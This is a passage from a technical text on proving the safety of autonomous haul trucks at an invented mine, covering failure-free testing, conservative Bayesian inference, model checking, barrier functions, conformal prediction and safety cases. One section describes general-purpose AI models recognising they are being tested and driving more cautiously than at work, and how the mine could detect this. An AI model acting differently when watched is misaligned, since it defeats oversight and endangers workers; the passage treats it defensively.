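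Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed limits, such as 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, that later writers attributed to them. How strict a claim engineers can support depends on the system and on how much testing they can do. The mine's bound of 1 in 1,000 is achievable and has a precedent in the nuclear industry. Salako and Zhao report that the protection system at the UK's Sizewell B power station had targets of 1 in 1,000 for the software-based part and 1 in 10,000 for a hardwired backup, so the software had the less strict target, as at the mine. If the two parts fail independently, these targets multiply to the 10⁻⁷ per demand that Littlewood and Strigini quote for the whole system.

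Some practitioners have concluded that safety engineers should stop demanding failure probabilities for software, because demanding numbers that nobody can demonstrate wastes money and encourages self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that without probabilities, nobody can settle which of the alternative practices makes accidents rarer. Their reply is convincing for a bound of 1 in 1,000, since a few months of staged demands can reveal a stop function that fails more often than that. It seems less convincing for a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour if no test could contradict it.

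### Using what the assessor already believes

The figure of 2,995 demands does not reflect anything the mine knew about the stop before the test. An assessor may already have grounds to trust the stop, for instance because engineers have verified the monitor's calculations or the detector did well in simulation. Bayesian methods combine prior beliefs with test results, but they normally require a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify a prior in that much detail, and when a test produces no failures, the arbitrary details can determine the result.

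Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which the assessor states the developers' target ε and a prior confidence θ that they achieved it. Countless priors fit those two numbers, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claimed bound *p* after the test.

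When the test produces no failures, that prior puts all its weight on two values. The share θ sits exactly at ε, because of all the stops that meet the target, this one is the least likely to produce a perfect record. The remaining 1 − θ sits just above *p*, because a stop that narrowly misses the bound is the bad stop most likely to get through. The assessor's confidence in the bound after *n* failure-free demands is then at least:

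$$C=\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Suppose an assessor at the mine is 90% confident that the stop fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000. A stop exactly at that target passes 830 demands with probability 0.92, and a stop just worse than 1 in 1,000 passes them with probability 0.44. Weighting these by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.828 and 0.044, so confidence in the bound is 0.828/0.872, or 95%. Assessors with different starting points need very different amounts of testing:

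| Prior confidence in 1 in 10,000 | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence in 1 in 1,000 | Confidence after 2,995 failure-free demands |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 830 | 99.3% |
| 50% | 3,270 | 93.7% |
| 10% | 5,710 | 62% |

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to driverless cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. A widely cited RAND Corporation study, which used no prior beliefs, found that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was as safe as those drivers. With the method, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than those drivers needs only 69 million such miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. For vehicles on restricted industrial sites, Zhao and colleagues use the same target and bound as the mine's, counted per mile, and find that fewer than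 1,000 failure-free miles would be enough with 90% prior confidence.

Those savings depend heavily on the starting belief. The assessor who needs only 830 demands was 90% confident before the test, which added five percentage points. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on verification, simulation and the record of similar systems. But by the (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) rule, a record alone justifies 90% only after eight similar stops have all been shown to meet the target, which would take about 30,000 failure-free demands for each stop. A high θ may be defensible for a simple monitor whose limits engineers can calculate. For a learned detector, a θ near 50% seems generous, and anything below about 56% makes the test longer than the 2,995 demands the mine would need with no prior.

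A test cannot support a bound stricter than the assessor's own target, however long it runs. An assessor who has said only that the stop probably fails on at most 1 demand in 10,000 has given no reason to think it does better, so the method returns zero confidence in a bound of 1 in 20,000. Bounds just above the target also take many demands to support. With 90% prior confidence in the target, a bound of 1.1 in 10,000 takes about 74,700 failure-free demands, compared with about 27,200 with no prior.

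A failure during the test can greatly increase the number of demands needed. After one failure, the least favourable assumption about a good stop is that it hardly ever fails, since that makes the observed failure most surprising. The assessor therefore has to state the lowest failure probability that is physically plausible. If this is 1 in a million, the assessor with 90% prior confidence needs about 7,660 demands, including the one that failed, instead of 830. If it is 1 in a billion, the number rises to about 14,560, because the failure is then stronger evidence that the stop is not good. In Zhao and colleagues' example of a car fleet that has had 43 fatal accidents, conservative inference requires 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion under RAND's method.

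A prior is conservative only for the exact claim that the assessor is checking. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that the least favourable prior changes if the assessor instead asks how likely the software is to handle its next demands without failing. At the mine, after 100 failure-free demands, the worst prior for the claim of 1 in 1,000 gives a 1.8 in 10,000 chance that the stop fails on the next demand. The worst prior for predicting the next demand gives 4.9 in 10,000. An assessor who reuses the first prior because it was labelled conservative would understate the risk by nearly two-thirds.

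### Tests that succeed for the same reason

The formulas so far treat each demand as an independent trial, but staged demands are often too similar to be independent. The crew may always park the pickup where it stands out against the bank, or the software that scores the tests may fail to register late detections. A faulty stopping function could then pass every test, and more demands of the same kind would not reveal the fault.

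Salako and Zhao extend conservative inference to an assessor who thinks the tests are probably independent but is not certain. In a simplified version of their calculation, let φ be the prior probability that the stop is worse than the bound and that its results are so strongly linked that it nearly always passes the entire test. The formula gains a term that does not shrink as *n* grows:

$$C=\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta-\phi)(1-p)^n+\phi(1-p)}$$

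For the assessor with 90% prior confidence, a doubt of only 1% has this effect:

| Failure-free demands | Confidence with no doubt about the tests | Confidence with 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 830 | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| 4,500 | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| 20,000 | over 99.9% | 92.4% |
| 50,000 | over 99.9% | 38% |

Confidence rises at first and then falls as failure-free tests accumulate, because a very long perfect record becomes implausible. A stop that fails on 1 demand in 10,000 has less than a 1% chance of passing 50,000 in a row, so by then a flawed test is the more likely explanation. At the scale of the mine's test programme, the loss of confidence is small and assuming independence does little harm. The assumption matters much more for strict claims. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 failure-free tests support a bound of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ with 99% confidence if the tests are independent.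 A prior probability of just 0.35% that successive results are positively correlated raises the bound about 2,000-fold, to 0.1.

If the assessor has good reason to think the software may contain no faults, a long perfect record no longer counts against it, because fault-free software would produce such a record. This may help with a short program in a nuclear protection system, but nobody can reasonably expect a learned detector to be perfect. Salako and Zhao also find that a few failures can help in the long run, because they show that the test doesn't pass everything. The mine can get some of this benefit by covering a sensor during a few approaches, with nobody in the pickup, and checking that the scoring software records a miss. This would expose a faulty scoring rule, but it wouldn't show whether the approaches were too easy.

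### Gaps in the operating record

A mine that relies on its operating records as well as staged tests has to know how complete those records are. The truck logs hard braking when the stop works, but if the stop misses a pickup and the driver swerves in time, the log may show nothing unusual. If the mine notices only half of the stop's failures, it needs 5,990 demands with no recorded failure, instead of 2,995, to support the same bound.

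Analysts can also credit the stop with successes it never had. Once a truck has braked, no one can observe whether it would have hit anything, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened from the data logged beforehand. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* warns that the result depends on the model they use. At the mine, needless stops vastly outnumber real demands. If analysts mistook just 1% of 24,000 needless stops for real demands, they would count about 242 successes a year instead of two. They would then reach 2,995 successes in about twelve years, but almost all of them would be needless stops.

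The study's own calculations deal with records that show a failure but not its type, such as whether a detector missed a hazard or raised a false alarm. The missing information does not affect the assessor's confidence if the record contains no failures, but it can matter greatly after a single failure. In one illustrative case, a detector makes its first error after about 900 billion correct decisions. Regaining 95% confidence then requires about 10 trillion more correct decisions if the assessor takes the type of error into account, roughly 1,000 times as many as if the assessor ignores it.

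An assessor may be unable to rule out that an accurate detector would make only false alarms and never miss anything. A single miss is then overwhelming evidence that the detector is not accurate, and in the worst case confidence stays at zero however many correct decisions follow. Assessors can avoid this if they have evidence, perhaps from similar detectors, that even good ones occasionally miss something. If old records do not show which errors were misses and which were false alarms, assessors can calculate the confidence for every possible combination and use the lowest, but it is far easier to log the type of each error when it happens.

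### Systems that can recognise a test

Every bound in this section also assumes that the machine behaves the same way in tests as it does at work. A detector can accidentally break this assumption. For example, if every staged approach uses the same clean white pickup beside a row of cones, and the training data includes recordings of earlier tests, the detector may have learned to recognise that scene better than any real one.

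General-purpose AI models, which are trained on huge collections of text and images to do many kinds of task, could create a more serious problem. Such a model might infer from the cones, the empty road or the wording of its instructions that it is being tested, and drive more cautiously than it would on an ordinary shift. Suppose it recognises a share *d* of the test demands and never fails on those. Only the other demands can reveal a failure, so the total number must be multiplied by 1/(1 − *d*). The mine needs 5,990 demands if the model recognises half of them, and about 30,000 if it recognises 90%. If the model recognises them all, no number of demands is enough.

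Repeating the same tests will not show how large *d* is. The mine can make recognition harder by staging demands unannounced during ordinary shifts, using unoccupied vehicles of the kinds that normally use the road. It can also compare how the trucks behave in tests and in everyday traffic, for example by measuring how far from a pickup they begin to slow down. If they consistently slow down earlier in tests, the test results probably overstate how safe the trucks are at work.

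Keeping a general-purpose model out of the protective stop avoids most of the difficulty. A model that only plans the driving affects the risk mainly through how often it fails to give way, and the mine can measure that rate in the about 200 real conflicts it has each year. Those conflicts contain no signs of a test for the model to detect.

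## Deriving a bound from a mathematical model of the machine

Staged demands can support a bound of 1 in 1,000 for the protective stop, but they do not use what engineers know about how the truck moves, senses its surroundings and brakes. Engineers can put that knowledge into a mathematical model and use it to calculate the probability of failure. Probabilistic model checking requires the probabilities of moving from one situation to the next, stochastic barrier functions require equations of motion and a description of the disturbances, and conformal prediction requires only a record of past predictions and their outcomes.

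### Probabilistic model checking

In this method, engineers describe the machine as a list of states, with a probability for each move from one state to another. If the next state depends only on the present one, the model is a Markov chain. A program such as PRISM then calculates the chance that the machine reaches a hazardous state.

Model checking, with or without probabilities, is the most common way to apply mathematical proof to robots. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, found it in 130 of the 181 papers they surveyed. Only 31 of the papers applied any such method to a learned component.

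Suppose a truck is travelling at 40 km/h when a parked pickup comes into view 100 m ahead. The truck has about five seconds before it must brake. To keep the model small, suppose also that the monitor checks for vehicles only once a second. The probabilities are illustrative.

| State | Next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pickup in view | Detected at the first look | 0.99 |
| | Missed | 0.01 |
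| Missed | Detected at the next look | 0.5 |
| | Missed again | 0.5 |
| Missed five times | Collision | 1 |
| Detected | Truck stops in time | 0.9998 |
| | Brakes fail, collision | 0.0002 |

The monitor misses the pickup on all five checks with probability 0.01 × 0.5⁴, or 6.25 in 10,000. Brake failures add about 2 in 10,000, so the stop fails on 8.2 demands in 10,000, within its limit of 1 in 1,000. This model is small enough to solve without PRISM, but one with several vehicles, changing weather and worn brakes could have millions of states.

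The arithmetic is exact, so any error in the bound comes from the model. If the chance of a repeated miss is really 0.6, the stop fails on 1.5 demands in 1,000, which is above its limit.

The result can be wrong even when engineers have measured both miss rates correctly. In this chain, a monitor that has missed the pickup four times is as likely to detect it at the next look as one that has missed it once. Suppose instead that 0.5% of pickups are so dusty that the monitor never detects them, and that it misses the others at random on 0.5% of looks. Engineers would still measure a 1% miss rate at the first look and 50% after a miss. But the monitor would miss about one pickup in 200 at all five looks, eight times as many as the chain predicts. Adding a separate state for dusty pickups would correct the model, but engineers would first have to recognize that it was needed.

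Transition probabilities also change with operating conditions. Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, propose recalculating the risk while the machine operates. (ODD stands for operational design domain, another name for operating conditions.) Their example is an autonomous ship among two types of crewed vessel. Each state combines the number of nearby vessels of each type with the time left before a possible collision.

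The software updates the transition probabilities as the ship sails and uses PRISM to calculate the chance of a failure within the next 50 situations. If that chance exceeds a limit, the software finds the situation with the worst result and bars the ship from continuing through it, which in practice means a crash stop. It then recalculates, and can bar up to four situations. The researchers tested 20 variants with random changes to the transition probabilities. A fixed controller broke at least one limit in every variant, while the adaptive one met both limits in 14.

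Those limits were very loose. One required the chance of a near-collision within 50 situations to be below 95%, which a ship could meet with a risk of nearly 6% in each situation. The study also used a simplified model rather than a physical ship. Its results are reasonable evidence that software can recalculate and respond in this way, but not that the ship would be safe. Barring a ship from a situation helps only if it can stop safely when it reaches that situation.

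### Stochastic barrier functions

A truck's position and speed change continuously, so a list of states describes its motion only roughly. A stochastic barrier function avoids the list by giving every possible state *x* of the truck a number *B*(*x*), which works like a danger score. It must meet three conditions:

1. *B* is never negative.
2. *B* is at least 1 in every unsafe state, such as being over the centre line of the haul road.
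3. From any safe state, *B* rises by no more than *c* on average in one time step.

If the truck starts in state *x*₀, the probability that it reaches an unsafe state within *N* steps is then bounded:

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe within }N\text{ steps})\le B(x_0)+cN$$

The average score starts at *B*(*x*₀) and rises by at most *c* per step, so after *N* steps it is at most *B*(*x*₀) + *cN*. An unsafe truck scores at least 1 and no truck scores below 0, so the probability of being unsafe cannot exceed the average score. To count trucks that cross the line and come back, the proof freezes the score at the first crossing. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) gives this bound, and *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues, 2022) gives it with different symbols.

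Suppose a haul at the mine takes ten minutes, or 6,000 steps of a tenth of a second. With illustrative values of *B*(*x*₀) = 10⁻⁶ and *c* = 10⁻⁹, the bound is 10⁻⁶ + 6 × 10⁻⁶, or 7 × 10⁻⁶ per haul.

The mine's 240,000 truck-hours a year contain 1.44 million such hauls, so a bound of seven in a million per haul allows about ten crossings a year. The mine might accept that many brief drifts over the centre line, but not that many collisions, for which its target is 0.002 a year, about 5,000 times lower. Meeting that target would require *c* to be about 2 × 10⁻¹³, even if *B*(*x*₀) were zero. The true risk may be far below the bound, but the calculation doesn't show that.

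Engineers usually have a computer search for *B* among polynomials. Mazouz and colleagues did this for neural networks that predict a machine's motion. They divided the possible states into regions and, within each, enclosed the network's output between two linear functions, which are easier to analyse. The method worked on networks with several layers and hundreds of neurons per layer. The guarantee applies to the motion the network predicts, so it is of little use if the real truck moves differently.

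Some researchers train a second network to act as *B*. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) points out that the third condition may then hold on the training data but fail elsewhere. It proposes a monitor that collects statistical evidence during operation that the barrier no longer fits the machine's behaviour.

### Where the disturbance model comes from

The third condition involves an average over disturbances, which are everything the equations of motion leave out, such as gusts, soft ground and a shifting load. Engineers can log the difference between predicted and actual movement at each step, then fit a distribution to the differences. Mazouz and colleagues assume a bell curve that stays the same over time. This assumption is risky on a haul road, because potholes and mud probably cause large deviations more often than a bell curve predicts.

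Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, work from recorded disturbances without assuming the shape of their distribution. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means a bound on risk with a stated confidence. Their method looks for a set of states that the machine would not have left under any of the recorded disturbances. To show with confidence 1 − δ that the chance of leaving the set is at most ε per step, it needs this many independent recordings:

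$$M\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+m\right)$$

Here *m* is the number of adjustable coefficients in the barrier function. With 20 coefficients, 95% confidence and an ε of 10⁻⁹, the mine would need 46 billion recordings. At ten a second from every truck, the fleet would take more than five years to collect them. It would actually take even longer, because successive recordings are not independent: a truck that is slipping now will probably still be slipping a tenth of a second later. The method can also fail to find any such set, particularly when the permitted risk is very low.

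All these bounds get weaker the longer the machine runs. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) proves that a machine has some chance of staying safe forever only if there is a set of safe states that no possible disturbance can push it out of. A truck standing on level ground with its brakes on is in such a set if no disturbance is strong enough to move it. Engineers can then bound the chance that a moving truck reaches this set safely. The proof requires known limits on how large a disturbance can be.

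Both methods also assume that the equations of motion are correct. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) describes strong guarantees as "generally infeasible" when neither the equations nor the disturbances are known, and instead provides guarantees that cover a single time step.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs no equations and works with any predictor, including a neural network that nobody can analyse. Suppose the mine's trucks predict where a moving pickup will be three seconds later. Engineers want a circle around each prediction that will contain the pickup 99.9% of the time. They calibrate it like this:

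1. They record *n* predictions and measure how far each one was from the pickup's actual position.
2. They sort these errors from smallest to largest.
3. For coverage of 1 − α, they multiply (*n* + 1) by (1 − α), round up, and take the error at that place in the list as the radius of the circle.

With 99 cases and 95% coverage, for example, the radius is the 95th smallest error. The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the old cases and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking, so it falls at or below the chosen place with probability at least 1 − α. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) applies the rule to a robot that balances on a ball and notes that the guarantee holds however the obstacles move.

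Coverage of 99.9% needs at least 999 cases. With 998, the rule requires the 999th smallest error, which does not exist. *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (2026) gives the general minimum as (1 − α)/α for coverage of 1 − α.

With exactly 999 cases, the radius is the largest error on record, and the 99.9% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. There is a 37% chance that their radius covers less than 99.9% of future cases. To be 95% confident that the largest error covers at least 99.9% of future cases, they need 2,995 cases, the same number that failure-free testing requires for a bound of 1 in 1,000.

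### Coverage in dust and over time

Coverage is also an average over conditions, which is why *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) calls it "marginal". At the mine, light dust accounts for 3% of encounters but 20% of demands. If engineers calibrate on ordinary encounters and all the misses occur in dust, the circles can fail in 3.3% of dusty cases and still achieve 99.9% coverage overall. They would then fail on 0.67% of demands, nearly seven times the advertised rate of 0.1%. The average could hide a similar weakness in night driving. Engineers can calibrate separately for each condition, but they need at least 999 cases in each, and separate calibration doesn't help with conditions that nobody has recorded.

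Exchangeability is doubtful for consecutive measurements. *Neural Barriers* (2026) calls it a strong assumption for such data, and in its experiments coverage was too low at first, then settled. Adaptive versions of the method adjust the radius as errors arrive. The version in *When World Models Lie* (2026) limits the share of time steps in which the error exceeds the radius, apart from some small allowances. Even if that share were only 0.1%, a ten-minute haul could include six bad steps in a row, lasting 0.6 seconds in total, and these could occur when a pickup pulls out.

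The guarantee in *Safe-Ballbot* applies separately to each moment in the future. A truck planning three seconds ahead in steps of a tenth of a second makes 30 predictions, which must all be right. Engineers can divide the permitted error among the steps, which raises the minimum number of cases from 999 to 29,999, or they can score each case by its worst step, which needs only 999 cases but usually gives larger circles.

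### From coverage to accidents on a robot arm

To get an accident rate from a coverage rate, engineers also need the chance that a prediction error leads to a collision. A truck that makes ten predictions a second with 99.9% coverage will be wrong about 36 times an hour, but nearly all of these errors will be harmless because the pickup is far away or heading elsewhere.

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) applies this conversion to an industrial robot arm working near a person. Cameras locate 13 of the person's joints, and a neural network predicts where each will be over the next 0.4 seconds. Conformal prediction puts a sphere around each joint, and the robot moves only if it can stop before touching any sphere.

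The researchers calibrated the spheres to contain 99.99% of joint positions. On recordings of a different person, 1.6 joint positions in 10,000 fell outside their spheres instead of the intended 1, perhaps because the two people moved differently. A whole prediction fails if any joint is outside its sphere at any moment, so a larger share of whole predictions failed, up to 1.3%. To find out how often these failures would matter, the researchers placed the failed predictions at random around a simulated robot 265 billion times. Four placements led to a contact that the safety check did not prevent.

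Allowing for chance, this puts the probability that a failed prediction leads to contact at no more than about 8 × 10⁻¹¹. The robot makes 900,000 checks an hour, so the dangerous failure rate is at most:

$$900{,}000\times0.013\times8.1\times10^{-11}\approx9.5\times10^{-7}\text{ per hour}$$

The researchers repeated the calculation for other ways of predicting the person's position:

| Method | Typical volume to avoid | Dangerous contacts in simulation | Upper bound per hour |
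|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the person may move at 2 m/s in any direction | 0.686 m³ | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| One conformal threshold for the whole prediction | 0.413 m³ | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Separate thresholds for each joint and moment | 0.090 m³ | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The network's own estimate of its uncertainty | 0.011 m³ | 24,722 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

Using the network's own estimate without calibrating it raises the bound about 17,000-fold. Separate thresholds leave the robot the most room to work. A single threshold makes the robot keep well clear when the network is very uncertain, but it gives a bound 50 times lower, so it seems the better choice where safety matters most.

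Thumm and colleagues give their main result with 99.999% confidence, but only for their simulated pattern of work, in which a person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour. If people spent ten times as long there, the rate would probably rise about tenfold. The result is just below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit for performance level d in the machinery standard ISO 13849-1. Collaborative robots commonly have to meet this level. The researchers call their result "necessary but not sufficient" because the standard also requires protection against hardware, software and common-cause failures, and their system has only one channel. In trials with a real arm, the robot always stopped before the person could reach it, but the researchers don't say how many trials they ran.

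### Error between the model and the machine

Supporters of these methods can fairly claim that no other guarantee covers so much. A barrier function covers every position and speed in the region it describes, whereas a test covers only one approach to one pickup. Critics also know what to check, because the proofs' assumptions are explicit. When a target is so strict that testing would take centuries, these methods may be the only way to calculate a figure.

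The main objection is that the guarantee holds for the model and not for the site. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) go further and argue that existing work does not achieve provable guarantees for learned components. Proof methods can handle only small networks or small changes to the input, and engineers often have no precise specification to check the component against. Bensalem and colleagues propose analysing the whole machine in a realistic simulation and the learned component on its own, then combining the statistical guarantees from both.

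A small chance that a model is wrong can add more risk than the model's bound allows for. Suppose the mine's engineers are 99% sure that their barrier model is right, and think that if it is wrong the truck might cross the centre line on 1 haul in 100. The overall probability is then 0.99 × 7 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 1.07 × 10⁻⁴ per haul. This is about 15 times the calculated bound, and a smaller *c* would barely reduce it.

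Defenders reply that engineers can measure the model's error and include it in the calculation. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), Akella, Ubellacker and Ames ran a model alongside real machines and found a limit on the difference between them that holds with at least a chosen probability. They added this limit to the model as uncertainty, which let them check a controller in simulation without further hardware tests. They demonstrated this on a four-legged robot and on the Robotarium, a laboratory of small wheeled robots.

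Any measurement of a model's error has to include random variation. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) tested a controller designed with an earlier method that assumed a simulator with no randomness. They ran it 1,000 times from the same starting point in a detailed simulator with random noise, and it hit an obstacle 44 times. Their own method allows for noise and, like the earlier one, lets the size of the error depend on the robot's state and the command it receives. But they measured the error between a simple model and the simulator, which they assume is close to reality, and did not measure the gap between the simulator and a real robot.

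The mine could apply the same idea to its brakes. Suppose the model predicts that a truck will stop in 42 m, and the worst overrun in 299 measured stops is 6 m. The engineers can then be 95% confident that a 48 m allowance is enough for at least 99% of stops. But the braking system is allowed to fail on at most 1 demand in 5,000, and supporting that figure this way takes 14,978 stops, as many as testing the brakes directly. The model is still useful because it may let engineers apply those results to other speeds and slopes, though they would have to check that the overrun follows the same pattern there. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) found that the model error for a walking robot differed between environments, so a figure from a dry road may not hold on a wet one.

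The guarantee in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) does not depend on the simulator's accuracy, although a poor simulator increases the amount of data needed from the real environment. Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three simulated benchmarks, using deliberately inaccurate simulators for training. A mine could collect the real-world data cheaply for braking and steering, but not for detecting pickups.

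## Building the safety argument and judging confidence in it

The invented mine now has a risk target, a design that limits the planner, results from staged demands and some calculations about braking. None of these is enough alone. For instance, thousands of successful tests of the protective stop are little evidence of safety if the planner can bypass the stop. Engineers connect these pieces in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions.

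### Claims, evidence and reasons for doubt

In their model arguments for autonomous systems, Bloomfield and colleagues build a case from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is facts such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence, or a set of narrower claims, supports a broader claim. Each step also needs a side claim stating the condition under which the step is valid. For example, when the mine multiplies the failure probabilities of its three layers of protection, the side claim is that each figure is the chance that a layer fails given that the earlier layers have failed.

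The table sets out the mine's case, with illustrative figures. The last two claims support the one about the stop.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Recorded reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver's risk of death in a truck collision is at most 1 in 100,000 a year | Multiplication of the three layers' bounds | 2,000 encounters per driver a year; half of collisions kill | Fuel delivery drivers may have 10,000 encounters |
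| Traffic separation fails in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters | Position records from all vehicles | Drivers respect road closures | The road layout keeps changing |
| The planner fails to give way in at most 1 in 100 conflicts | Records of about 200 conflicts a year | The planner's software stays the same | Trucks may not log conflicts they fail to notice |
| The stop fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands | 4,093 staged demands without a failure | Staged demands resemble real ones | Dust may defeat the planner and the stop together |
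| The planner cannot bypass the stop | Inspection of wiring and software | Nobody adds another route to the motors | A remote-control mode might go round the monitor |
| A truck that detects a vehicle 100 m away can stop in time | Braking model and measured stops | 40 km/h limit; sound brakes | On a wet 10% descent, it needs 129 m |

Safety engineers call a reason for doubt a defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, like the 129 m stopping distance in the last row. The mine can remove that defeater by limiting trucks to 35 km/h on wet descents and rewording the claim. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim that may still be true. For example, if the crew staged every demand in clear weather, the results are poor evidence of performance in dust. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) expect engineers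 to refute every defeater or show that the remaining doubt carries negligible risk.

They also separate what engineers measured, such as "the stop passed 4,093 staged demands", from what engineers want to conclude, such as "the stop fails on at most 1 in 1,000 real demands". Much of the doubt lies in the step from the first to the second. Engineers can judge that step by comparing how likely the evidence would be if the conclusion were true with how likely it would be if the conclusion were false. A stop that fails on 1 demand in 10,000 has a 66% chance of passing all 4,093, while a stop right at the 1 in 1,000 limit has a 1.7% chance, so the result is about 40 times more likely from the better stop. But if the staged approaches are too easy, both stops will almost certainly pass, and the result will do little to distinguish them.

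### Combining the bound with the doubt about it

Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the stop fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000. This is the assessor's own probability that the claim is true. It differs from the 95% confidence given by a failure-free test, which means that a stop worse than the bound would pass at most 5% of the time. Using 1 in 1,000 in the collision calculation would ignore the assessor's 5% doubt that the stop meets that bound. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues work out what failure probability the assessor can justify using instead in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011).

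Let *y* be the bound and *x* the doubt about it. With probability 1 − *x*, the claim is true and the stop fails with probability at most *y*. With probability *x*, the claim is false, and in the worst case the stop always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most:

$$(1-x)\,y+x=x+y-xy$$

For the mine, this gives 0.05 + 0.001 − 0.00005, or about 0.051, which is 51 times the bound. With two demands a year, the mine could expect a collision every ten years instead of every 500. To justify using 1 in 1,000 in the calculation, the assessor would have to be 99.91% sure of a stricter bound, 1 in 10,000. The final figure can't be lower than the doubt *x*, however strict the bound is.

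Bishop and colleagues consider this result too conservative for practical use when the assessor has only prior beliefs, but they show that a little testing improves it greatly, because a stop that always fails can't pass even one test. If the assessor starts out 95% sure and the stop then passes 50 representative demands, which the crew could stage in three days, the worst case falls from 0.051 to about 0.0014. Further successes bring the figure closer to 0.001 but never below it, unless the assessor allows some chance that the stop has no faults.

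So how serious the 0.051 is depends on what the assessor doubts. If the assessor suspects that a slightly unreliable stop passed by luck, the risk is small, because a stop that fails on 1 demand in 100 would almost never pass 4,093 in a row. But if the doubt is that the scoring software may not register failures, or that the staged approaches may be nothing like real demands, the successes don't limit how badly the stop might perform at work, and the worst case still applies.

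### The value of an independent backup

A company can also limit the harm if its main claim turns out to be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for this, which they take from guidance by the International Atomic Energy Agency:

$$R=P_{\text{ok}}R_{\text{ok}}+(1-P_{\text{ok}})R_{\neg\text{ok}}$$

*P*ₒₖ is the probability that the safety argument is correct, *R*ₒₖ is the risk if it is correct, and *R*¬ₒₖ is the risk if it is not. Suppose the mine can be sure that trucks fail to stop on no more than 1 demand in 100 even when the claim about the detector is false. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.0015.

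| What the assessor believes | Worst-case failure probability | Expected collisions per year |
|---|---|---|
| 95% sure of 1 in 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.10 |
| 99% sure of 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| 99.9% sure of 1 in 1,000 | 0.0020 | 0.0040 |
| 95% sure, with a certain limit of 1 in 100 if wrong | 0.0015 | 0.0029 |
| Same, but only 95% sure of that limit | 0.0039 | 0.0079 |

A simple backup that works 99 times in 100 is therefore worth more than raising confidence in the detector from 95% to 99.9%, and it is probably much cheaper. At the mine, position transmitters on the pickups could trigger the brakes without using the detector.

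The last row assumes that the doubts about the detector and the backup are independent. This assumption can be wrong even if the two devices share no parts. If engineers tested both with the same faulty scoring software, both claims may be false for the same reason, and the figure could return to 0.051. The mine should therefore have a separate team test the backup with different equipment.

A second program written for the same task is a weaker backup than it appears. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, separately written programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Les Hatton later estimated from the same data that a majority vote among three programs was still five to nine times more reliable than a single program. This gain is useful but much smaller than the hundredfold improvement the mine's operators want.

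Another advantage of a very simple backup is that engineers may be able to argue that its software contains no dangerous faults. In *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, Bertolino and Strigini (1998) think that more than 90% confidence in this can be plausible for a short, thoroughly checked program that compares a sensor reading with a threshold. They calculate that a protection system that fails on 1 demand in 1,000 has a 94% chance of having no failures if it faces two demands a year for 30 years, as the mine's fleet does. If engineers are 99% sure that the system has no faults, that chance is at least 99%, however many demands it faces.

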